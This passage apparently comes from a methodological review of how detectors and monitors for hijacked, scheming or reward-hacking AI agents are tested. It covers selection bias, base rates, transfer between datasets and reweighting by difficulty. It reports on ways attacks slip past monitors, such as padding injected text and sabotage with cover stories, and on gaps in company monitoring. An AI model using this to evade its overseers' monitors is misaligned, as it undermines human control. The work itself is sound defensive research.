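- **Budget.** *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of tools for testing language models, records queries, elapsed time and computation separately, because an attack can be cheap by one measure and expensive by another. None of these captures human effort. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first.
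- **Stopping rule.** An attacker may stop at the first success, at the first alarm, or when the budget runs out. Researchers also have to decide when to stop improving the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise.

A curve of recall against attacker budget is more informative than a single score, because readers can look up the recall at the budget they expect an attacker to have. If recall is still falling at the largest budget tested, the last point on the curve is only an upper limit on recall against a more persistent attacker.

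## Whether scores survive a change in how cases were chosen

If a detector's score depends heavily on how researchers chose its test cases, the score should change when other researchers choose them. The most direct test is to run the detector on a second dataset, but two datasets rarely differ only in how their cases were chosen. The agents may also have different tools and work in different domains, a different model may have written the transcripts, and the harmless cases usually come from a different source.

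A detector's score may change on a new dataset because the attacks are harder or easier to catch, which is the effect the first section's formula describes. But the detector may also have learned cues that occur only in its training data, and can then fail even on easy new attacks. Testing a detector that trained on neither dataset helps separate these explanations.

### An audit of eleven evaluations

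Researchers seldom test whether the scores of hijacked-agent detectors hold up when the test cases are chosen differently. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or malfunctioning agents in records of their actions. In the test sets that mixed bad and harmless runs, the share of bad runs ranged from 16% to 86%, but no single evaluation varied it. Six evaluations did not test on a second dataset, and the other five did so only partially, for example on outside data that had bad runs but no harmless ones.

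In a study published in October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift's synthetic runs and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. They set each detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the training attacks reached, because a company deploying a detector has no labeled test set to tune it on.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Before they changed the dataset, they worked out what would happen if only the share of attacks changed. If a share π of all sessions contains a hijack, then the share of alarms that are correct is

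**precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)**

One detector, a logistic regression on tool counts and simple features such as run length, had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At its threshold, it caught 77.1% of the attacks and flagged 19.2% of the harmless runs. About half the runs in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of the detector's alarms were correct.

Now suppose that 2% of sessions are attacked. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 contain a hijack, and the detector catches 15.4 of them on average. It also flags 188.2 of the 980 harmless sessions. Its precision is 15.4/(15.4 + 188.2), or 0.076, which means about 12 false alarms for every hijack it catches. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.004. The detector's AUROC, recall and false positive rate are the same in all these calculations. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*,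 Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call overlooking the attack rate's effect on precision the base rate fallacy.

Precision also depends on which harmless runs are in the test. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the harmless runs in the test. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if none of the harmless runs were hard negatives and 0.039 if all of them were. The choice of harmless runs alone can therefore triple a detector's reported precision.

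A higher AUROC helps less than one might expect. A small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 0.238. Its recall was 68%, below the 80% its threshold was meant to give.

### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

The table shows AUROCs for the five trained detectors. For the last column, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same designs on some AgentDojo user tasks and tested them on others.

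| What the detector reads | AgentDrift only | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | AgentDojo only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral features | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behavioral features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behavioral features and tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Each step's meaning (a rebuilt DriftNet) | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

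None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones.

The trained detectors failed on AgentDojo because of what they had learned from AgentDrift, not because AgentDojo's attacks are harder. AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompt for judging an agent's actions, had no training on either dataset. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, its AUROC was 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo, so AgentDojo was easier for it. The 0.930 may be somewhat optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, but the last column of the table also shows that detectors can learn to recognize AgentDojo's attacks.

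Part of the problem was unfamiliar tools. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and they account for 7.5% of the tool calls. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in AgentDrift's own test runs. The tool-sequence detector's score fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below that of the detector that read only behavioral features, which stayed at 0.830. Hiding some tool names at random during training avoided nearly half of this loss, raising the tool-sequence detector's score to 0.794.

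Abbasi and colleagues trained the word-based detector on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested it on the fifth, where every tool was new. Its AUROC never dropped below 0.980, so unfamiliar tools don't explain why it failed on AgentDojo. Its AUROC fell to chance only there, where the source of the transcripts, the way the attacks were built and the meaning of the labels had also changed. Abbasi and colleagues say their evidence can't show which of these differences caused the failure. Finding the cause would take pairs of datasets that differ in only one respect.

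The detector may well be relying on writing style, because AgentDrift's wording differs between categories of run. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary benign training runs and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits barely changed the detector's score on AgentDrift, which means many other words must also indicate the category.

The detectors that didn't read the text relied on a different shortcut, the length of tool outputs. In AgentDrift, tool outputs tend to be shorter in attacked runs, and adding 1,200 characters to each injected text cut the recall of the logistic regression with tool counts from 77% to 3%. In AgentDojo, however, tool outputs are slightly longer in hijacked runs than in harmless ones. An attacker who writes the injected text also controls its length, although nobody tested whether the padded injections would still work.

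The transferred detectors' AUROCs also depended on how failed attacks were treated, rising to between 0.57 and 0.65 when Abbasi and colleagues added AgentDojo's failed attacks to the harmless cases. They rose because the detectors scored these attacks even lower than ordinary runs, not because the detectors had become better at finding hijacks. The low scores probably arose because the detectors' harmless training examples had included AgentDrift's failed attacks.

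Even AlignmentCheck, which ranked runs well on both datasets, had very different false alarm rates on them. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% of those in AgentDrift, which include the hard negatives. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.320 with AgentDojo's runs and 0.054 with AgentDrift's. The 0.320 figure is uncertain because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs.

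### What detectors learn from their harmless cases

Even within one dataset, a detector can learn a shortcut if the harmless cases allow it. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) trained probes on a Qwen model's activations during AgentDojo tasks. The model took an unsafe action in 141 runs. In 99 others it read an injection but did nothing unsafe, and 40 runs contained no injection.

The usual approach is to train a probe to separate unsafe runs from all others. A probe trained this way mostly learned to detect injections. It perfectly separated the 99 resisted attacks from the 40 clean runs, although both groups were harmless. It was much worse at predicting, before the agent acted, which attacked runs would turn unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.67.

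When Sinha trained the same kind of probe only on runs with injections, its AUROC on this prediction rose to 0.76. A logistic regression reached 0.85, or about 0.80 when the test used new user tasks. A classifier that read only the visible text did equally well, so the improvement came from better training cases rather than access to the model's internals. The shortcut also varied between models. On Mistral-7B, a probe trained the usual way scored harmless runs with an injection *below* clean ones.

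Comparing a detector with a simple rule can reveal such shortcuts without a second dataset. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* for systems that look for intruders in records of a computer's activity. Their rule flagged any program name or path that had not appeared in training. On four public datasets, it matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures. A more elaborate model clearly improved on the other learned detectors only on the dataset with the most complete and varied descriptions of programs and files. On the other three, a high score is weak evidence that a detector has learned to do more than spot new names.

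### One classifier on many sources

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested one classifier on bad cases from several sources. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely it was that an agent had intentionally broken the rules its developer had set. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged about 0.1% of a set of about 3,000 transcripts meant to resemble ordinary use, most of which were chatbot conversations.

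At that threshold, recall ranged from 0% to 85% depending on where the bad cases came from. On METR's natural reward hacks, recall was 7%.

The researchers had not trained the classifier on any of these sources and used the same threshold for all of them, so the spread must come from the cases. But the sources differed in several ways at once: the kind of misbehavior, the setting, and whether the agents discussed their aims openly. Recall was very low for some of the subtler synthetic agents, such as those that gave a cover story in their reasoning while sabotaging research.

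The exact percentages are fragile because only three flagged transcripts set the threshold. With so few, the classifier's long-run flag rate on similar transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. The ratings were also whole numbers, so moving the threshold by one point could change the flag rate a lot.

The threshold also helps explain the 7%. The 3,000 ordinary transcripts included 26 of METR's reward hacks. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the transcripts, or three, can catch at most three of those 26 hacks (12%), however good the classifier is. Two of the three flagged transcripts were reward hacks, and the third was ambiguous. If the researchers had left the 26 hacks out, they would probably have needed a lower threshold to flag 0.1% of the remaining transcripts, and recall would have been higher.

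METR's best detector caught 87% of the hacks in MALT, but at a 5% false positive rate and with a different prompt, so the detector's ability alone doesn't explain the gap.

### Monitors tuned on synthetic scheming

The best evidence for transfer comes from monitors for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers and users don't share. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 synthetic runs. A single language model wrote half of the runs in full, including the tools' replies, and for the other half one model played the agent while another simulated its tools.

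The researchers tried 15 prompts with each of three language models and chose the prompt and model pair that did best on each synthetic set. They then tested these monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents had used real software in five test environments. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 20%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1.

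The two monitors scored 0.866 and 0.853. For comparison, Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 separate runs from the test environments, and it scored 0.81. They caution that this tuning was limited and covered only some of the environments. Still, there was no sign that tuning on synthetic runs had made the monitors worse.

One likely reason is that choosing among 45 combinations of prompt and model allows little fitting to the quirks of a dataset, whereas the detectors trained on AgentDrift could give every word or tool its own weight. Tuning the best scheming-detection prompts more heavily mostly did not improve results on the test runs and sometimes made them worse, which Storf and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

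The selection rules also changed less than the transcripts did. For both the synthetic runs and the test runs, researchers told a model to pursue a secret harmful goal, chose goals that were clearly severe, and checked that the misbehavior happened. Storf and colleagues dropped about 49% of the test runs with a secret goal because the agent had not achieved that goal. Their result is good evidence that a monitor can work with new tools and a new source of transcripts. It is weaker evidence about failed, ambiguous or natural misbehavior, which both datasets largely lacked.

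In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) tested a monitor on cases further from its training data. They trained it on 7,836 runs from five sources, including the two synthetic sets, and tested it on six other benchmarks. It caught 87.4% of the harmful runs at a 1% false positive rate. Like the training data, these benchmarks mostly had agents pursue a harmful goal alongside an ordinary task.

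A later test of the monitor used runs in which 15 models solved programming problems and sometimes copied expected outputs from the test cases into their code. With the threshold set on the earlier benchmarks, the monitor flagged 1.1% of the legitimate runs, almost exactly the intended rate, but it caught only 28% of the 124 reward hacks.

A single programming problem accounts for much of this drop. It supplied 69 of the 124 hacks, and in these the agents had added the sample output to a solution that was already correct. The monitor flagged 3% of them, compared with 60% of the hacks on the other four problems. A different mix of problems could have put its overall recall anywhere between 3% and 60%. Ferrao and Kumar chose to separate this problem from the others after seeing the scores, and they note that its label depends on the agent's intent, which is hard to infer from the agent's actions.

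Even the 60% is well below 87.4%. Reward hacking differs from the sabotage and theft in the training data, and that difference may explain the remaining gap just as well as any change in how researchers selected the cases.

### Malware from another app store

Malware researchers can change one part of a dataset and keep the rest the same. TESSERACT's tests changed the dates of the apps, and Arp and colleagues changed where the malware came from. They first trained and tested two Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play, kept the same harmless apps, and trained and tested the detectors again.

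Recall fell from 96% to 85% for DREBIN and from 88% to 73% for the other detector, OPSEQS. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

The harmless apps were the same both times, so they can't explain the drop. Part of the drop seems to have occurred because the detector had partly learned which store an app came from, since the web address play.google.com was one of the five features that best identified harmless apps. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to recognize because it had to get past Google's own checks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

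A common labeling rule can produce this mixture by accident. In a random sample from AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps, about 80% of the apps come from Google Play. But about 70% of the apps flagged by at least 10 antivirus products come from Chinese stores. A researcher who requires 10 detections before calling an app malware will therefore collect most of the malware from Chinese stores and most of the harmless apps from Google Play.

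### From sandboxes to real computers

Researchers usually train behavior-based malware detectors on recordings of programs running in a sandbox. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three such designs on recordings from the computers of an antivirus company's customers. The company had recorded only programs that its earlier checks could not classify as harmful or harmless.

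At a 1% false positive rate, these detector designs catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests. The best of them caught about 17% when trained on sandbox recordings and tested on real computers. Training on recordings from real computers raised this to about 49%.

The programs and the environment both changed between the sandbox test and the test on real computers, and Kaya and colleagues estimated how much the choice of programs mattered. They took a detector that caught 93% of malware in one sandbox and resampled its test set to match the mix of malware families found on the real computers. Recall fell to 63%, although every recording still came from the sandbox. The mix of families thus accounts for about 30 of the 77 percentage points that recall lost between the sandbox and the real computers.

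The other 47 points can't all be due to the environment. Kaya and colleagues matched the malware families but not the harmless programs. The harmless programs on the real computers included many Windows Defender updates, which change a system in the same kinds of ways as malware. Like other hard negatives, such programs lower recall at a fixed false positive rate. Malware that had slipped past the company's earlier checks may also be harder to catch than other members of its family.

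But the environment clearly mattered. In one sandbox, a particular file name appeared in the recordings of 9% of the training programs, all of them malware, apparently because of software installed on that sandbox. The file name never appeared in the other sandbox. A detector that relies on such a file name will do well only in the sandbox where it was trained.

The recordings also provide a more direct test of agreement filters than the malware-family experiments did. Kaya and colleagues applied such a filter by removing every program flagged by 1 to 19 antivirus products, which was 28% of the test programs from real computers. The recall of the detector trained on real computers rose from 49% to 67%. Some of that increase may come from removing wrong labels, since a program counted as malware if six products flagged it but as harmless if only five did.

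## Whether difficulty can be measured and corrected for

Kaya and colleagues corrected a test set for difficulty, using malware family as the measure, when they resampled their sandbox malware to match the families found on real computers. Builders of AI test sets could do the same if they could sort attacks into groups that detectors catch at different rates and find out how common each group is in real use. Some already do the sorting. MonitoringBench, for example, is a set of 2,644 successful attacks, graded by difficulty, for testing detectors that watch coding agents.

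### Ways to grade an attack

Researchers could grade an attack's difficulty by the time a skilled person would need to carry it out. This grade doesn't depend on any detector, so they can compare it across studies. But it measures how hard the attack is to carry out, not how hard it is to detect, and METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found no convincing link between the length of a side task and how easily detectors caught it.

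Attacker effort is a better guide to detection if it means the effort spent on hiding, as it does in the units Allagan and colleagues used for disguising phishing sites. Researchers can measure this effort only by attacking a particular detector, so they have to measure it again when the detector changes. A more skillful attacker may also later find a disguise that takes less effort, so any measured effort is an upper limit on the effort needed.

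Sorting attacks by type takes little work, and incident reports can give some idea of how common each type is. How well this sorting works depends on the detector. In AgentDrift, the attack patterns predicted the simple baseline's recall very well but DriftNet's hardly at all.

Researchers can also show an attack to several people and count how many notice it, much as Bigelow and colleagues did with drug doses. This measures detection difficulty without using a detector, but it takes many reviewers. If half of all reviewers would notice an attack, there is a 19% chance that at most one in a group of five will. People and language models may also find different things hard. A typical HackBench transcript would take a person more than ten hours to read, so people might miss a hack because they were tired.

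The easiest way to measure detection difficulty is to run a panel of detectors on every case and count how many fail. This is circular, because the difficulty scores come from the same kind of results they are supposed to explain.

Suppose four detectors each catch any attack with probability 0.8, independently, and all attacks are equally hard. About 18% of the attacks will get past two or more of the four by luck alone. If a researcher labels those attacks "hard", each of the four detectors will catch only 46% of them on average. A fifth detector that is equally good but wasn't used to label the attacks will catch 80%.

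Grading each attack's difficulty with every detector except the one under test would solve the problem in this example. In practice, many detectors share a base model and its weaknesses, so researchers would also have to leave out detectors built on the same model as the one under test. Each detector would then have its own set of grades, so "hard" would mean something slightly different for each.

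### NSL-KDD

Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues used a panel to rebuild a popular test for network intrusion detectors in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009). The original data were records of simulated network connections, some normal and some attacks. About three quarters of the test records were duplicates, and detectors scored so well on the rest that it was hard to tell which detectors were better.

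The researchers trained each of seven common machine-learning methods on three random samples of 50,000 records. The resulting 21 classifiers then labeled every record in the data. All 21 agreed on the correct label for 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records.

After removing duplicates, the researchers grouped records by how many classifiers got them right and sampled from each group, keeping a smaller share of larger groups. They kept 90% of a group with 10% of the records, but only 17% of the easiest group, which had 83% of the test records.

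| Classifiers that were right | Distinct test records | Records kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 589 | 585 | 99% |
| 6–10 | 847 | 838 | 99% |
| 11–15 | 3,540 | 3,378 | 95% |
| 16–20 | 7,845 | 7,049 | 90% |
| All 21 | 64,468 | 10,694 | 17% |

The new test set, KDDTest+, has 22,544 records. A harder version, KDDTest-21, contains only the 11,850 records that at least one of the 21 classifiers got wrong.

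The counts in the table show roughly how much this lowered scores. The 21 classifiers had an average accuracy of between 94% and 97% on the distinct test records. On KDDTest+ it was between 80% and 90%, and on KDDTest-21 between 62% and 82%. (These are ranges because most groups cover several possible counts.)

Tavallaee and colleagues then retrained the same seven methods and tested them on the old and new sets. Only the support vector machine (SVM) did better on KDDTest+ than on the original test set, where its accuracy was 65%. It had misclassified one very common record in the original set, and that record now counted only once. Its improvement therefore came from removing duplicates, not from sampling by difficulty.

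The SVM also shows how fragile the grades are. All 21 graders had correctly classified the same 87% of the original test records, which gave those records the easiest possible grade. Three of the graders were SVMs, but the retrained SVM, which used different training data, correctly classified only 65% of the test records. It therefore misclassified at least 22% of the test records even though they had the easiest grade.

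Tavallaee and colleagues think the new sets measure detectors' abilities more accurately. Scores on these sets do differ more between good and bad detectors. But the methods tested on the sets had also been used to rate the difficulty of the examples, so Bowman and Dahl's objection to tests built from a model's failures applies here too, especially to KDDTest-21.

### The item-response model

Counting failures gives every detector an equal vote, although a miss by a strong detector is better evidence of a hard case than a miss by a weak one. Item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, avoids this by estimating the skill of the detectors and the difficulty of the cases together. In a common version,

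**P(caught) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(s − b)))**

Here *s* is the detector's skill, *b* is the case's difficulty, and *a* is the case's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong detectors from weak ones. A detector whose skill equals the case's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it. If *a* is 2, a detector one unit less skilled has a 12% chance, and a detector one unit more skilled has an 88% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%.

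To fit the model, researchers should first set the detectors' thresholds to give the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a detector that flags nearly everything will appear very skilled. Researchers then need a table of which detectors caught which cases, with a row for each detector and a column for each case. A program searches for the skills, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed results most probable.

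An item-response model can compare detectors tested on different cases, because it doesn't need a result for every detector on every case. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated eight security products, some of which faced mostly easy attacks and others mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average success put the third-best first and the second-best fifth, while the item-response model recovered the true order.

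The test was favorable because Kang generated the results from the same model and simulated 500 trials for each product on each type of attack it faced. The method also needs enough overlap between the cases that different products face. Kang warns that gaps can still bias the estimates if they follow a pattern the model doesn't account for.

Real test sets usually have few detectors and many cases, which makes the estimates unstable. Two studies fit the item response theory model to safety benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers and prompts as the cases. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used between 29 and 82 language models for each benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used up to 192 language models and 5,255 prompts.

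Even that many models were too few for the standard method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two random halves and fit each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. Adding assumptions about which values were plausible raised this to 68%. Studies of misbehavior detectors usually test far fewer models. AutoMonitor-Bench tested 22 language models as detectors, and RH-Detect tested six.

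Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also dropped prompts on which every model had the same result, since these give no information about how the models differ. This lack of information is a bigger problem for misbehavior detectors, because the attacks that no detector on the panel catches are the ones a safety team most needs to know about. The data can show that these attacks are hard, but not how hard.

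A single skill number may not describe detectors well either. Under the model, a more skilled detector is more likely to catch any given case, but a detector that reads actions and one that reads reasoning may each catch attacks that the other misses. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in AI models' results across benchmarks, while three explained 77%.

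The circularity remains because the model still estimates difficulty from the detectors' failures. Adding the same number to every skill and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions, so a difficulty of 2 means nothing unless you know which detectors were on the panel.

The model is more useful for reducing the number of cases a test needs. A case is most informative about a detector that has about a 50% chance of catching it, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose prompts this way to estimate scores on several benchmarks from about ten prompts each. But if researchers choose attacks that a detector catches about half the time, its recall on them will be near 50% however good it is. They need to convert the result into an estimate for the full set, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

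### Reweighting by difficulty group

With a grade for each attack, researchers can correct for a test set that has the wrong mix. The hard-leaning rule in the first section kept 30 easy, 90 medium and 70 hard attacks out of 1,000, and measured recall was 0.592. In the target population, the shares were 60%, 30% and 10%. To correct the result, we multiply the detector's recall in each group by the group's share of the target population and add up the results:

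**0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.81**

This is the detector's true recall. The same calculation also corrects the 0.887 from the easy-leaning rule.

The corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few cases. Each of the 30 easy attacks stands for 20 attacks in the population, while each of the 70 hard ones stands for about 1.4. Missing one more easy attack would lower the estimate by 2 percentage points, but missing one more hard attack would lower it by only 0.14 points.

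Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the test set. If there are no hard attacks, the detector's recall on them could be anything from 0 to 1. The easy and medium groups contribute 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78, and the hard group could add between 0 and 0.10, so overall recall is between 0.78 and 0.88. The width of this range equals the missing group's share of the population. A researcher who averaged over only the other two groups would report 0.87, near the top of the range.

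The correction requires two assumptions. The first is that researchers know what share of attacks in the target population falls at each difficulty level. If hard attacks were really 30% of the population and easy ones 40%, true recall would be 0.68, and the corrected estimate of 0.81 would be 13 points too high. If researchers knew nothing about the shares, they could say only that recall was between 0.30 and 0.95.

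The second assumption is that the detector has the same recall within each group in both settings. This fails if the inclusion rule also favors the harder attacks within a group. In the extreme case, a detector has zero recall in every group of a test set made from its own misses, so the corrected recall is also zero whatever the weights. Kaya and colleagues' experiment shows a less extreme failure, since matching the malware families accounted for less than half of the drop in recall between the sandbox and real computers.

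NSL-KDD avoids this problem because Tavallaee and colleagues chose records at random within each group. A record in the easiest group of KDDTest+ represents six distinct records in the original test data, and one in the hardest group represents about one. With these weights, a researcher could estimate any detector's accuracy on all the distinct records. This works even for the seven methods used to grade the records, because the weights correct for the sampling that lowered their scores. The estimate would still apply only to the simulated network, which Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledge may not represent real networks well.

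### Planting known attacks

A company can instead plant attacks in its own traffic and use the detector's recall on them to estimate how many real attacks it missed. If the detector catches real and planted attacks at the same rate, then

**real attacks ≈ real attacks caught × attacks planted / planted attacks caught**

Suppose a detector catches 400 of 500 planted attacks, or 80%, and 410 real ones. If its recall on real attacks is also 80%, there were about 512 real attacks and it missed about 102. But if its recall on real attacks is actually 41%, there were 1,000 and it missed 590. In that case, the first estimate is too low because the planted attacks were about twice as easy to catch as the real ones.

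Software testers have used this method since the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits Harlan Mills of IBM with the idea of "seeding" programs with known errors. In an example from *Software Quality*, a magazine article, testers who find 70 of 100 planted faults can assume that about 30% of the program's own faults remain. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, warns against trusting such estimates too much but considers them "better than a seat-of-the-pants guess".

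The Air Force report also gives an example with errors of different difficulty. A program has 2,000 errors, including planted ones, of which 60% are easy to find, 30% medium and 10% hard, the same shares as in the attack example. A tester finds 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones. If 100 of the 2,000 errors are planted, with the same mix of difficulty, the tester should find about 24 of the 60 easy planted errors, 5 of the 30 medium ones and none of the 10 hard ones. So 29 of the 580 errors found are planted, and the estimated total is 580 × 100/29, or exactly 2,000. Subtracting the 100 planted errors leaves 1,900 of the program's own.

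The estimate is right even though the tester found no hard errors, because the planted errors had the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the tester would have found about 40, and the estimate would have been 1,450. Chance also affects the estimate, which rises to about 2,231 if the tester happens to find only 26 planted errors.

Planted cases can also be too hard. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) concludes that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by simple automatic changes to the code are similar to real ones. If a detector catches 80% of real attacks but only 40% of planted ones, the estimated number of real attacks will be twice the true number. For AI agents, Griffin and colleagues found that results depend so heavily on how the test attacks are made that any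 claim about real attacks needs an explicit argument that the test attacks resemble them.

### How companies test their monitors

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published in 2026 by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. A detector reads records of the agents' past actions, and human reviewers examine the records it flags. OpenAI and Anthropic test these detectors on synthetic attacks, which are records constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about this kind of monitoring.

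GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's system works. Anthropic reports how often its detectors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer after passing through later filters, which can discard flagged records. Suppose the detector flags 90% of attacks, the later filters pass on 70% of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of the attacks they see. The whole system then catches about 50% of attacks.

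OpenAI reports that its detector flagged every record that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. In effect, such a test uses human detection as its measure of difficulty and includes only the easiest cases.

GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of AI output they monitor, for each kind of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers
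- the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
- the delay between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they might face, because the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

A detector can't catch attacks in output it doesn't monitor, so the share of attacks it catches overall depends on how much output is monitored. If 20% of attacks happen in unmonitored output, a system that catches 50% of the others catches only 40% overall. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers don't disclose how much of their internal agents' output they monitor. It also cites a pilot study in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts) entirely. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's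 detectors had not been running on the evaluations involved.

### What a dataset report should disclose

A dataset report should state how many cases each filter dropped, broken down by type or difficulty. The table gives these counts for the 1,000 attacks, with the first section's two inclusion rules applied one after the other.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
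| Dropped by the easy-leaning rule | 60 | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Dropped by the hard-leaning rule | 513 | 105 | 3 | 621 |
| Attacks in the test set | 27 | 45 | 7 | 79 |
| Recall in the test set | 95% | 70% | 30% | 75% |

By these counts, each easy attack in the test set stands for about 22 collected attacks, each medium one for about 7, and each hard one for about 14. Reweighting then gives a recall of 81%. A reader with only the last two entries in the "Total" column could not tell whether 75% was too high or too low.

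Real datasets sometimes provide such counts. AgentDrift reports how many drafts its format check rejected in each domain, which made it possible to estimate the effect of the missing banking hijacks. The counts should cover everything the pipeline drops, including failed attacks, cases with disputed labels, overlong transcripts, and drafts in the wrong format. If builders also keep the dropped cases, other researchers can run detectors on them and measure how a filter changed recall.

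Builders should explain how they graded difficulty and give the name and version of every detector used to grade or select cases, because those detectors and closely related ones may score too low. They should also report recall and the number of cases for each group. The 30% recall for hard attacks in the table comes from only seven cases, so catching one more would raise it by 14 percentage points.

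The harmless cases need the same treatment, because they determine the detector's threshold. If builders remove harmless runs that look suspicious, they should report how many, since a detector in real use would encounter such runs.

Finally, the report should state what population the first row of the table represents. If the 1,000 attacks are everything that reviewers found in a random sample of traffic, the corrected recall of 81% applies to attacks that reviewers can recognize. If a language model was instructed to write them, the 81% applies only to attacks that this model writes when given those instructions. In both cases, the count of dropped cases cannot include attacks that nobody found or thought to write.
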